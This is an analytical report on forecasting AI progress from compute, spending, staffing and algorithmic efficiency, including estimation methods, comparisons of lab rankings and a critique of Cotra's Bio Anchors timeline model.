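The change came from how OpenAI divided the compute. Developers first pre-train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then use post-training to make it more useful. They used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed much better ways to train models to reason at length before answering, largely through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For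 example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million, cutting the total cost by a factor of about nine.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI lacked the time, the experimental compute and perhaps the training data to do so, and that competition from Anthropic and others discouraged it from waiting.

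The saving changes how much capability a given amount of compute yields, but compute still matters. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level in eight months, and further increases would then add heavily to total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected training compute to start growing again, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

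The tenfold saving is a rough figure from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. But the pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. A civil servant who ranked models by training compute during this period would often have picked the wrong model as the best.

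Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering, which limits how far their results apply today. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, compute was still the largest influence on frontier progress, but its share fell.

### Experiments and answers

A model's training compute usually means the compute used for its final training run. Developers also use compute to test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of the research budget goes to final runs at three companies. The figures for OpenAI come from press reports, while the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

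| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are uncertain, and they measure spending rather than operations. Experiments often leave chips idle, so their share of operations may be smaller than their share of spending. But the pattern is the same at companies of very different sizes, and it helps explain GPT-5. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller. Compute may have helped OpenAI find the better method as well as train the model.

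A company can also skip some failed experiments if it learns from publications, rumours or a rival's model which methods work. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to test it.

Developers also need compute to answer users' queries. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its products. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that a new data centre will be used to train a better model. Using more compute to answer questions can also raise a reasoning model's score, because the model can work for longer on each question. The same model, with the same training compute, can therefore get different scores.

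### How outsiders estimate a training run

Few developers now report the compute behind their best models, so outsiders have to reconstruct it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out two main methods. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of data, an analyst can count the operations:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters that processes 10 trillion tokens once therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a model activates only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count.

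The other method uses hardware data, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, typically 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. OpenAI reported that its image model iGPT-L took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations a second and 30 per cent utilisation, this comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

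Epoch AI labels each estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative". There should be a 90 per cent chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of a confident estimate, a factor of 10 of a likely one, or a factor of 31 of a speculative one. The top of a speculative estimate's range is therefore almost 1,000 times the bottom.

When developers publish too little for either method, analysts can estimate compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. They can be useful for filling gaps in a list, but using them to show that compute explains scores is circular. Epoch AI warns researchers to leave them out of such analyses.

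Estimates of a model's training compute can differ widely, by a factor of about 60 for GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a figure from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates for closed models. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, apparently worked out from benchmark scores. Hardware evidence suggests a figure in between. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which comes to between 9 × 10²⁵ and 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the usual utilisation.

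On the hardware figures, compute at the frontier grew between about 115-fold and 890-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, not 5,000-fold. If each tenfold rise still adds 0.79 to the log-odds, compute accounts for roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the improvement, instead of more than all of it. (Re-estimating the equation with different compute figures would change the 0.79 too.)

When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without LifeArchitect.ai's estimates, DeepSeek V3 became the best late model and compute remained the largest contributor. However, their table for this check gives a total gain of 2.5, while the two models' scores imply about 1.8 and the four contributions add up to 1.2. Growth in compute still looks like the main reason that frontier models without reasoning training improved, but these inconsistencies make its exact share much less certain than "80 to 90 per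 cent" suggests.

### Counting chips from satellite pictures

Data centres are harder to hide than training runs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find them through news reports, company statements and satellite images, then estimate their capacity from the cooling equipment. Modern AI chips produce so much heat that most sites have rows of large fans outside or on the roof. Researchers count and measure the fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the fans can remove. From this they work out how much electricity the computers can draw and how many chips that would run.

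An H100 draws 700 watts, but its share of the server and other equipment brings the total to about 1,450 watts. A building that supplies 100 megawatts to its computers could therefore run roughly 69,000 H100s.

Researchers can check estimates of a data centre's capacity against its permits. American data centres usually need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and power. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building.

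Epoch AI thinks 80 per cent of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is far more accurate than most estimates of training compute. It has still made large mistakes. Its researchers once misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Cooling equipment is also harder to identify at Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside. The database covers only an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone.

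Satellite images can show a data centre but not who is using its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and the terms for a particular site are often secret. World totals don't help much either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was probably used for other companies' models and for systems that recommend posts or advertisements.

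### What developers disclosed by 2026

OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory to have published its total computing capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in those two years, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. That brought it to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't reveal how much of its compute goes to the laboratory.

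Disclosure about individual models is patchier. Inflection reported the training compute of Inflection-2 directly, and Meta published enough detail about Llama 3.1 for a fairly precise estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave only a rough cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the tens of millions of dollars. For reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI says only that training probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It does not estimate their training compute from their benchmark scores, because these models also use extra compute when answering.

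Information about the closed models of 2026 is even scarcer. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that it had limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models released after early 2025. LifeArchitect.ai has a page on GPT-6 Astra, *GPT 6*, but only institutional clients can see its figures for the model's parameters and training data. A civil servant without a subscription can't use it to check Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. She can learn more about a laboratory's total computing capacity than about the resources used to train its latest model.

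### Better methods with the same compute

Even perfect figures for compute would leave out algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how fast this efficiency grows by finding the first model to reach a certain capability, then looking for later models that match it with less compute. It also measures how much capability rises when compute is held fixed. Estimates also depend on which models researchers include. The yearly rates below are rough conversions of the published totals.

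| Evidence | Total gain in efficiency | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of language models over ten years | More than 10,000-fold | At least 2.5-fold |
| Methods shared across the field, MMLU-Pro | 7.5-fold | About 3.5-fold |
| Methods shared across the field, MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems) | 11-fold | About 4.4-fold |
| Smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on MMLU-Pro | 50-fold | At least 5.7-fold |
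| The same, including small developers | Nearly 8,000-fold | At least 36-fold |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses the ten-year figure, which is an earlier estimate, and the other figures come from Mertens and colleagues. The highest rates are for reproducing a modest score with less computing power, so they are weak evidence about the frontier. Gains may also not come at a steady yearly rate. In the main MMLU-Pro estimates, all of the 7.5-fold gain appeared between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third.

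*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that some improvements save a larger share of compute in big training runs than in small ones, so the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Efficiency may also improve more slowly if compute stops growing, so forecasters cannot assume that one trend will continue without the other.

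Suppose they do continue separately, training compute grows fourfold a year, and the best model on an exam like MMLU-Pro now scores 20 per cent. The equation from Mertens and colleagues then gives very different forecasts depending on efficiency:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute and efficiency combined, after three years | Forecast score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64-fold | 51% |
| 2.5-fold | 1,000-fold | 73% |
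| 3.5-fold | About 2,700-fold | 79% |
| 6-fold | About 14,000-fold | 87% |

Someone who counts only chips is in effect using the first row, and would probably forecast too little progress. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, it adds almost as much as the growth in compute. The civil servant can roughly estimate the current rate without technical training by finding the smallest model that matches last year's best score, then comparing its training compute with that of the model that set the score. She will need models whose size and training data are public, but developers of the best models increasingly don't publish these details.

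## Do spending and staffing show which laboratory will succeed?

The richest AI laboratories compete mainly with one another, so the civil servant also needs to know whether the richer of two rivals usually builds the better model. She can compare their models using the Intelligence Index, a single score that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis calculates from benchmarks in areas such as programming and science. The company revises the benchmarks several times a year, and Raschka (2026) warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The scores below therefore all come from version 4.3, released in September 2026.

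Anthropic's funding and staff figures come from the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, as reported in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The data centre sizes, in megawatts (MW) of power for computing equipment, are estimates from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Dashes mark figures that are missing or too uncertain to compare.

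| Company | Money | Largest data centre, November 2026 | Staff | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $50 billion planned for compute in 2026 | Stargate Abilene, 824 MW | – | 53 |
| Anthropic | $141.1 billion raised by June 2026 | New Carlisle (with Amazon), 1,037 MW | About 5,300 | 53 |
| Meta | $72.2 billion capital expenditure in 2025 | – | – | 48 |
| Xiaomi | – | – | – | 46 (its own figure) |
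| DeepSeek | – | – | – | 36 |
| Google | $91.4 billion capital expenditure in 2025 | – | – | – |
| xAI | $86 billion raised by its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026 | Colossus 2, 946 MW | – | – |
| Mistral | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | – | – | – |

The three highest scores belong to companies with tens of billions of dollars, but Xiaomi, a Chinese company best known for its phones, was only two points behind Meta. Two of the missing scores are available on version 5.0 of the index. Google DeepMind reports 59 for its own Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra, while Raschka's list shows 26 for Mistral Large 4. Mistral has raised far less than the American laboratories, so its low score fits the idea that resources matter.

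The figures in the money column are not directly comparable. Google and Meta spend on search and advertising as well as AI. Anthropic has spent little of the money it raised. At the end of June it still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, only $9.4 billion less than investors had put in. Published totals for Anthropic's commitments also differ, even when they come from the same prospectus. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up its named compute contracts to roughly $637 billion, thezvi puts its compute commitments at about $800 billion, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives $900.9 billion for all long-term purchases and leases.

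### Contenders and winners

The compute each laboratory uses is a better basis for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.62 million. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been using the most.

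In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google, the laboratory with the second-most compute, seventh. Meta was third, followed by xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis announced that Google had the best model on its index.

This makes any correlation between resources and success very unstable. The correlation between the five laboratories' ranks by compute and by index position is about 0.3 for early September, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. Google's new model raised it to 0.7 for 28 October, assuming that Meta and xAI still came fourth and fifth. Complete figures for all eight companies would not help much, since a correlation of 0.7 among eight cases is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.94.

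Compute was better at identifying the group the leaders came from. OpenAI led a new Artificial Analysis benchmark in January with 50 points, followed by Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48, according to The Decoder. Anthropic was first in June and July, and Google in late October. These were the three laboratories with the most compute at the end of 2025. If three different leaders were picked at random from the five laboratories, the chance of getting these three would be one in ten, so the match is encouraging but could easily be luck.

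The wider group of contenders was harder to predict. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50 points in mid-July, up from two in early June. A forecaster who had named the five laboratories with the most compute would have missed Moonshot and Z.ai, which were among the six, and wrongly included Google.

Among the leaders, moderate differences in compute seem to matter little. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 46 per cent more compute than Anthropic. If OpenAI had put all of that advantage into training, the equation from Mertens and colleagues would predict that its score on an exam would rise from 80 to about 82 per cent. Nine months later, the two companies tied at 53. Kim argued in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Anthropic would suffer for underestimating demand.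 Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that investors saw the difference in compute as a sign of Anthropic's discipline, and wanted OpenAI's shares less.

Causation also runs in both directions, because a laboratory with a good model attracts customers and investors, who then pay for more chips. Some of the link between compute and success at the end of 2025 therefore came from earlier success.

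### Meta's second attempt

In 2025, Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital projects and released Llama 4, a weak model for a company with that budget. This is partly because capital spending is a poor measure of the compute available to Meta's AI researchers. The equipment will last for years, and Meta uses some of its chips to recommend posts and target advertisements. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute that year, about a tenth of Meta's capital spending, but by December it was probably using slightly more compute than Meta's laboratory.

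Money did let Meta try again after Llama 4. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data-labelling company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory, and offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million. The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. By October, Meta's Muse Wonder was second on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks models on professional tasks. It had 1,857 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 1,866, but each score has a margin of error of about 25 points, so the two were effectively level.

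A forecaster who relied on Meta's spending in early 2025 would have been wrong about 2025 but right about 2026. This suggests that resources predict success better over two or three years, because a rich company has time to correct its mistakes. But a poor laboratory can also become rich in that time. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A ranking by 2023 spending would have placed Anthropic far behind Google and Meta, although it was one of the leaders in 2026.

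Growth in spending might have been a better clue than the amount spent. Anthropic's compute spending is now growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's rises by about a third each year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as an example to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to such growth. Forecasters would still have needed to know in 2023 which small laboratory would attract the money.

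### xAI's data centres

In September 2026, xAI had the largest operating data centre in the world by power, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But its Grok 4.7 model scored about the same as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters). In July, Grok 4.5 scored three points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.

xAI does not use all of these chips itself. Epoch AI lists xAI as the owner of the older Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, and Epoch AI (2026) notes an agreement for Anthropic to use Colossus 2 from June 2026. SpaceX, which merged with xAI, rents capacity to Google too. Anthropic expects to spend up to $120.5 billion on compute from SpaceX's AI business and Nvidia. At the end of 2025, xAI itself was using the least compute of the five laboratories.

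SpaceX has plenty of money. It raised $86 billion when it listed in June, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). It may have decided that renting out chips paid better than training models on them. That decision would weaken forecasts of Grok's success, even though it could benefit SpaceX's shareholders.

The advantage of having the largest data centre is also short-lived. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so seven months after setting the record, a site that hasn't grown will have half the capacity of the largest. By November, New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2 in power, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity.

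### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, is the usual example of success without great resources. According to its technical report from December 2024, training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that was built on V3 and matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks.

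The $5.6 million covered one training run and, as DeepSeek stated, excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people compared it with rivals' total spending. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost roughly 900 times as much. Counting only Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI's final training runs lowers the ratio to about 86, and those runs produced several models. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. That figure is uncertain, and the servers could also serve users and train later models, but even a small fraction of it would far exceed the cost of one run.

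DeepSeek probably trained V3 very efficiently. But the civil servant can't work out from the final run how much a newcomer would have to spend to do the same, because she can't see the failed experiments.

DeepSeek also fell behind. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis described its V4 Pro and two other Chinese models, one of them Xiaomi's, as comparable to leading proprietary models for between half and one-sixth of the price. By September, an updated V4 Pro was 17 points behind the leaders. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted in August that Alibaba's Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, was only one point behind V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion.

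The Chinese laboratories as a group have done well with limited access to advanced chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. But not all of these laboratories are poor. Xiaomi sells phones and cars in huge numbers, and its row of the table has dashes because outsiders know so little about its AI budget.

### Hires, departures and retention

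Staff numbers are harder to compare than money. Epoch AI's *AI companies* explains that OpenAI's total includes many support staff, whereas Google may count people in similar jobs outside its AI division. Companies also differ in how much work they give to outside contractors. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an earlier attempt to collect such figures, noted that no frontier AI company was both independent and publicly traded, so none had to publish the data. Anthropic's prospectus does include such data.

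Meta's recovery is some evidence that senior hires matter more than headcount. Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, while its new laboratory was working on Muse Spark. But the company changed its leadership, research methods and compute at about the same time, and we cannot separate their effects from one case alone.

OpenAI's experience is evidence against relying heavily on staff departures to predict a laboratory's success. In 2024 it lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, its chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and its co-founder John Schulman. Many observers took this as a sign of decline, but in January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index.

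Retention rates are a broader measure of staffing than a few famous departures. In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had the two highest scores in Google's comparison of October 2026, by one or two points. This is weak evidence because the sample is very small, and high retention may be a result of success rather than a cause, since people have good reason to stay at a company whose shares are rising fast.

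Two of the people who left OpenAI founded companies that test how much reputation and funding can achieve without a large organisation. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and raised about $3 billion within a year. The company said its first product would be safe superintelligence and that it would release nothing before then. It was not among the six laboratories above 50 points in July 2026, but under that plan the lack of a product is not yet evidence of failure. Investors have no public results to judge it by.

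Murati's company, Thinking Machines, raised $2 billion in 2025. By January 2026, three of its co-founders had left, one for Meta and two for OpenAI. That November, it released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that scores 20 on the index, while the leading models score nearly three times as much. But Artificial Analysis found that Inkling performed well for its small size, so the company may have found a more efficient design that it has yet to apply at a larger scale.

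These start-ups seem heavily funded compared with ordinary companies, but not compared with Anthropic, which spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the $5 billion that the two start-ups raised in those early rounds would have lasted just over three months. Their results so far are weak evidence against the importance of resources, but they do suggest that a famous founder cannot quickly make up for having much less compute.

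### Code written by Claude

Headcount may also be becoming a less useful indicator. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. According to Mint, the prospectus puts Claude's share of contributions at 90 per cent for September and states that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If AI does more of the work, a laboratory with 2,000 engineers and plenty of compute might outperform one with 5,000 engineers and little compute.

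Anthropic produced all of these figures itself, and it sells Claude to programmers, so high numbers are good advertising. The prospectus deserves somewhat more trust than a blog post because investors can sue over false statements in it. Two of the figures are also hard to reconcile. If each engineer now produces 45 times as much code as in 2024 and still writes 10 per cent of it by hand, each is writing 4.5 times as much by hand as before, which seems unlikely. The two figures probably measure different things, such as the number of contributions and the number of lines.

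More code does not necessarily mean more progress. An AI system can write long programs where a person would have written short ones, and someone has to check the extra code. The bottleneck may be deciding which experiments to run, or waiting for chips to run them on.

An outsider could instead look at how much a laboratory spends on AI assistants for its own staff. Epoch AI found that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. At that rate, use would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the growth can't continue for long. While it does, last year's headcount is a very poor measure of how much work a laboratory can do.

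### How long a lead lasts

The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones roughly indicates how long a resource advantage lasts. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated this delay at six to seven months for cybersecurity tasks. The best open-weight model at the time was Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The lag can be much shorter on other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 56, was the best model people could use in June because the higher-scoring Claude Fable 5 was unavailable. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 scored 57 one month later.

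These figures probably understate the full lead, because laboratories have better models in development than the ones they sell. Open-weight developers may also owe some of their progress to their rivals' models. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include laboratories training their own models on Claude's answers. On revenue of $33 billion in nine months, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. If Anthropic stopped these laboratories, the lag might grow even if nobody's resources changed.

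A lag of six or seven months is short compared with the civil servant's three-year question. If one leading laboratory builds a system that can run a chemistry project, others will probably have something similar well before the three years are up, unless the first one arrives near the end. Choosing the winner therefore matters less to her. It matters more to an investor, because customers switch more slowly than technology spreads. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies, which make many of the best open-weight models, earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

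## Do resource models predict dates better than a plain trend line?

If several laboratories will probably have similar systems within months of one another, the civil servant mainly needs to know when the first will arrive. She could estimate that date in two ways without judging anyone's methods. A resource model estimates how much compute a capability requires and when a developer will be able to afford it. Trend extrapolation extends the trend in past results without modelling its causes.

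The best-known resource model, usually called Bio Anchors, comes from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra first had to estimate how much compute such a model would need with 2020 methods. Nobody knows, so she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and considered several estimates of how much computation had gone into "training" it. Epoch AI's summary lists these estimates, called anchors, and the weight she gave each.

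| Anchor | Weight | Typical compute needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 15% | 10³² |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within about 32 years | 20% | 10³⁷ |
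| All the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
| More than any of these | 10% | – |

"Feedback" here means how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Training takes fairly little compute if seconds of experience are enough, but each lesson takes far more if the model needs months.

Cotra then estimated how quickly developers would close the gap. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years and that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double about every two years, up to a limit of 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP. The model gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Its median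 was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

A simplified version shows how the parts fit together. GPT-3, the most advanced model in 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP to train. The middle of Cotra's distribution falls in the 12-day row, at 3 × 10³⁴, so developers had to increase compute 300 billion-fold. The wait is:

years = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Effective compute counts halving the operations a task needs as equal to doubling the chips. Each year, rising spending multiplies it by 1.41, falling prices by 1.32 and better algorithms by about 1.3, for a combined growth of 2.4 times a year. At that rate the wait is 30 years, which gives a date of 2050. This estimate ignores the limit on spending and the spread of anchors, but it is within two years of Cotra's median.

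### One bad input

In 2026, Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's report in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with data from Epoch AI. Cotra had been roughly right about spending and the price of compute, years before the boom in data centres. Her big mistake was to assume that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30 per cent a year, when it actually improved by about 200 per cent a year.

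Cotra's main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who rebuilt six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is an improvement of 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers can improve performance on a narrow task with a clear score more easily than across a broad collection of abilities. But later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with few simple compute savings left, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve. Cotra had warned that she had done very little research on this input.

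| Yearly growth in effective compute | Basis | Date in the simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | Cotra's inputs | 2050 |
| 5.6-fold | Cotra's inputs, with threefold algorithmic progress | 2035 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's data for all inputs | 2031 |

Correcting one number halves the 30-year wait. Astral Codex Ten gives a higher figure for the growth Cotra expected, 3.6-fold, which would put the date at 2041. When Crox put Epoch AI's data into a later version of the model, by Tom Davidson, he got 2030. Alexander is impressed that this matches current opinion, but nobody has built transformative AI yet, and current opinion could also be wrong.

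The odd-looking anchors mattered less than many critics thought. If the model needed 1,000 times more compute, the predicted date would be eight years later at Cotra's growth rate, but only three years later at the actual rate. Her full range was much wider, however. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that it covers more than 20 orders of magnitude, and questions whether the report should make anyone much less uncertain. Even at the actual rate of 10.7-fold growth a year, compute would take 19 years to grow by 20 orders of magnitude.

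Some early critics came close to finding the error. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was mostly an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and mentioned in passing that the algorithmic forecast relied on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who had two more years of data, correctly expected faster algorithmic progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because Cotra used single values for important growth rates instead of ranges. Using ranges would probably have raised the chance of early dates above 8 per cent.

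Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He thought that if existing techniques would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Alexander agrees that this was a good reason to expect earlier dates, but sees no new technique big enough to bear it out. Others reply that training models to reason at length was such a technique. But Epoch AI estimated that it reduced the pre-training compute needed by a factor of ten. That is only about one year of growth at the actual rate, so it explains little of a 20-year error.

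David Schneider-Joseph, a reader, found a different problem, which Alexander passed on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that AI was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so it is unclear why the result should describe the algorithms of 2020. If it described the algorithms of 2015 or 2025 instead, threefold yearly progress would make the requirement wrong by a factor of about 240.

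### Did social pressure choose the date?

Some readers doubted that one bad number, the rate of algorithmic progress, explained the forecast. They suspected that a date in the 2050s sounded respectable in 2020, and that if Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the answer looked reasonable again. She could have done this without being dishonest. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, in the same direction as opinion around her, and attributed the change largely to more thought and discussion, not to events. She made several changes to the model to get there, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so the model could have produced other dates from the start.

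Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice over the input that proved wrong, because only one study measured what she needed. That is a decent defence of the input, but not of her decision to use a slower rate than the study measured. Outsiders can't determine anyone's motives, but they can check that people in a different position made similar mistakes.

### Superforecasters' budgets

Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast several of the same inputs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their answers with Cotra's, and a second post by Hadshar compares them with a newer resource model from Epoch AI. The tournament's yearly growth rates come from its forecasts for 2024 and 2050. The table compounds each rate to 2025.

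| Source | Starting cost of the largest run | Growth a year | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million in 2024 | 6.4–11% | $37–39 million |
| Tournament experts | $60 million in 2024 | 5.7–19.5% | $63–72 million |
| Epoch AI's model | $60 million in 2023 | 34–91.4% | $108–220 million |
| Cotra, 2020 | – | – | $1 billion |

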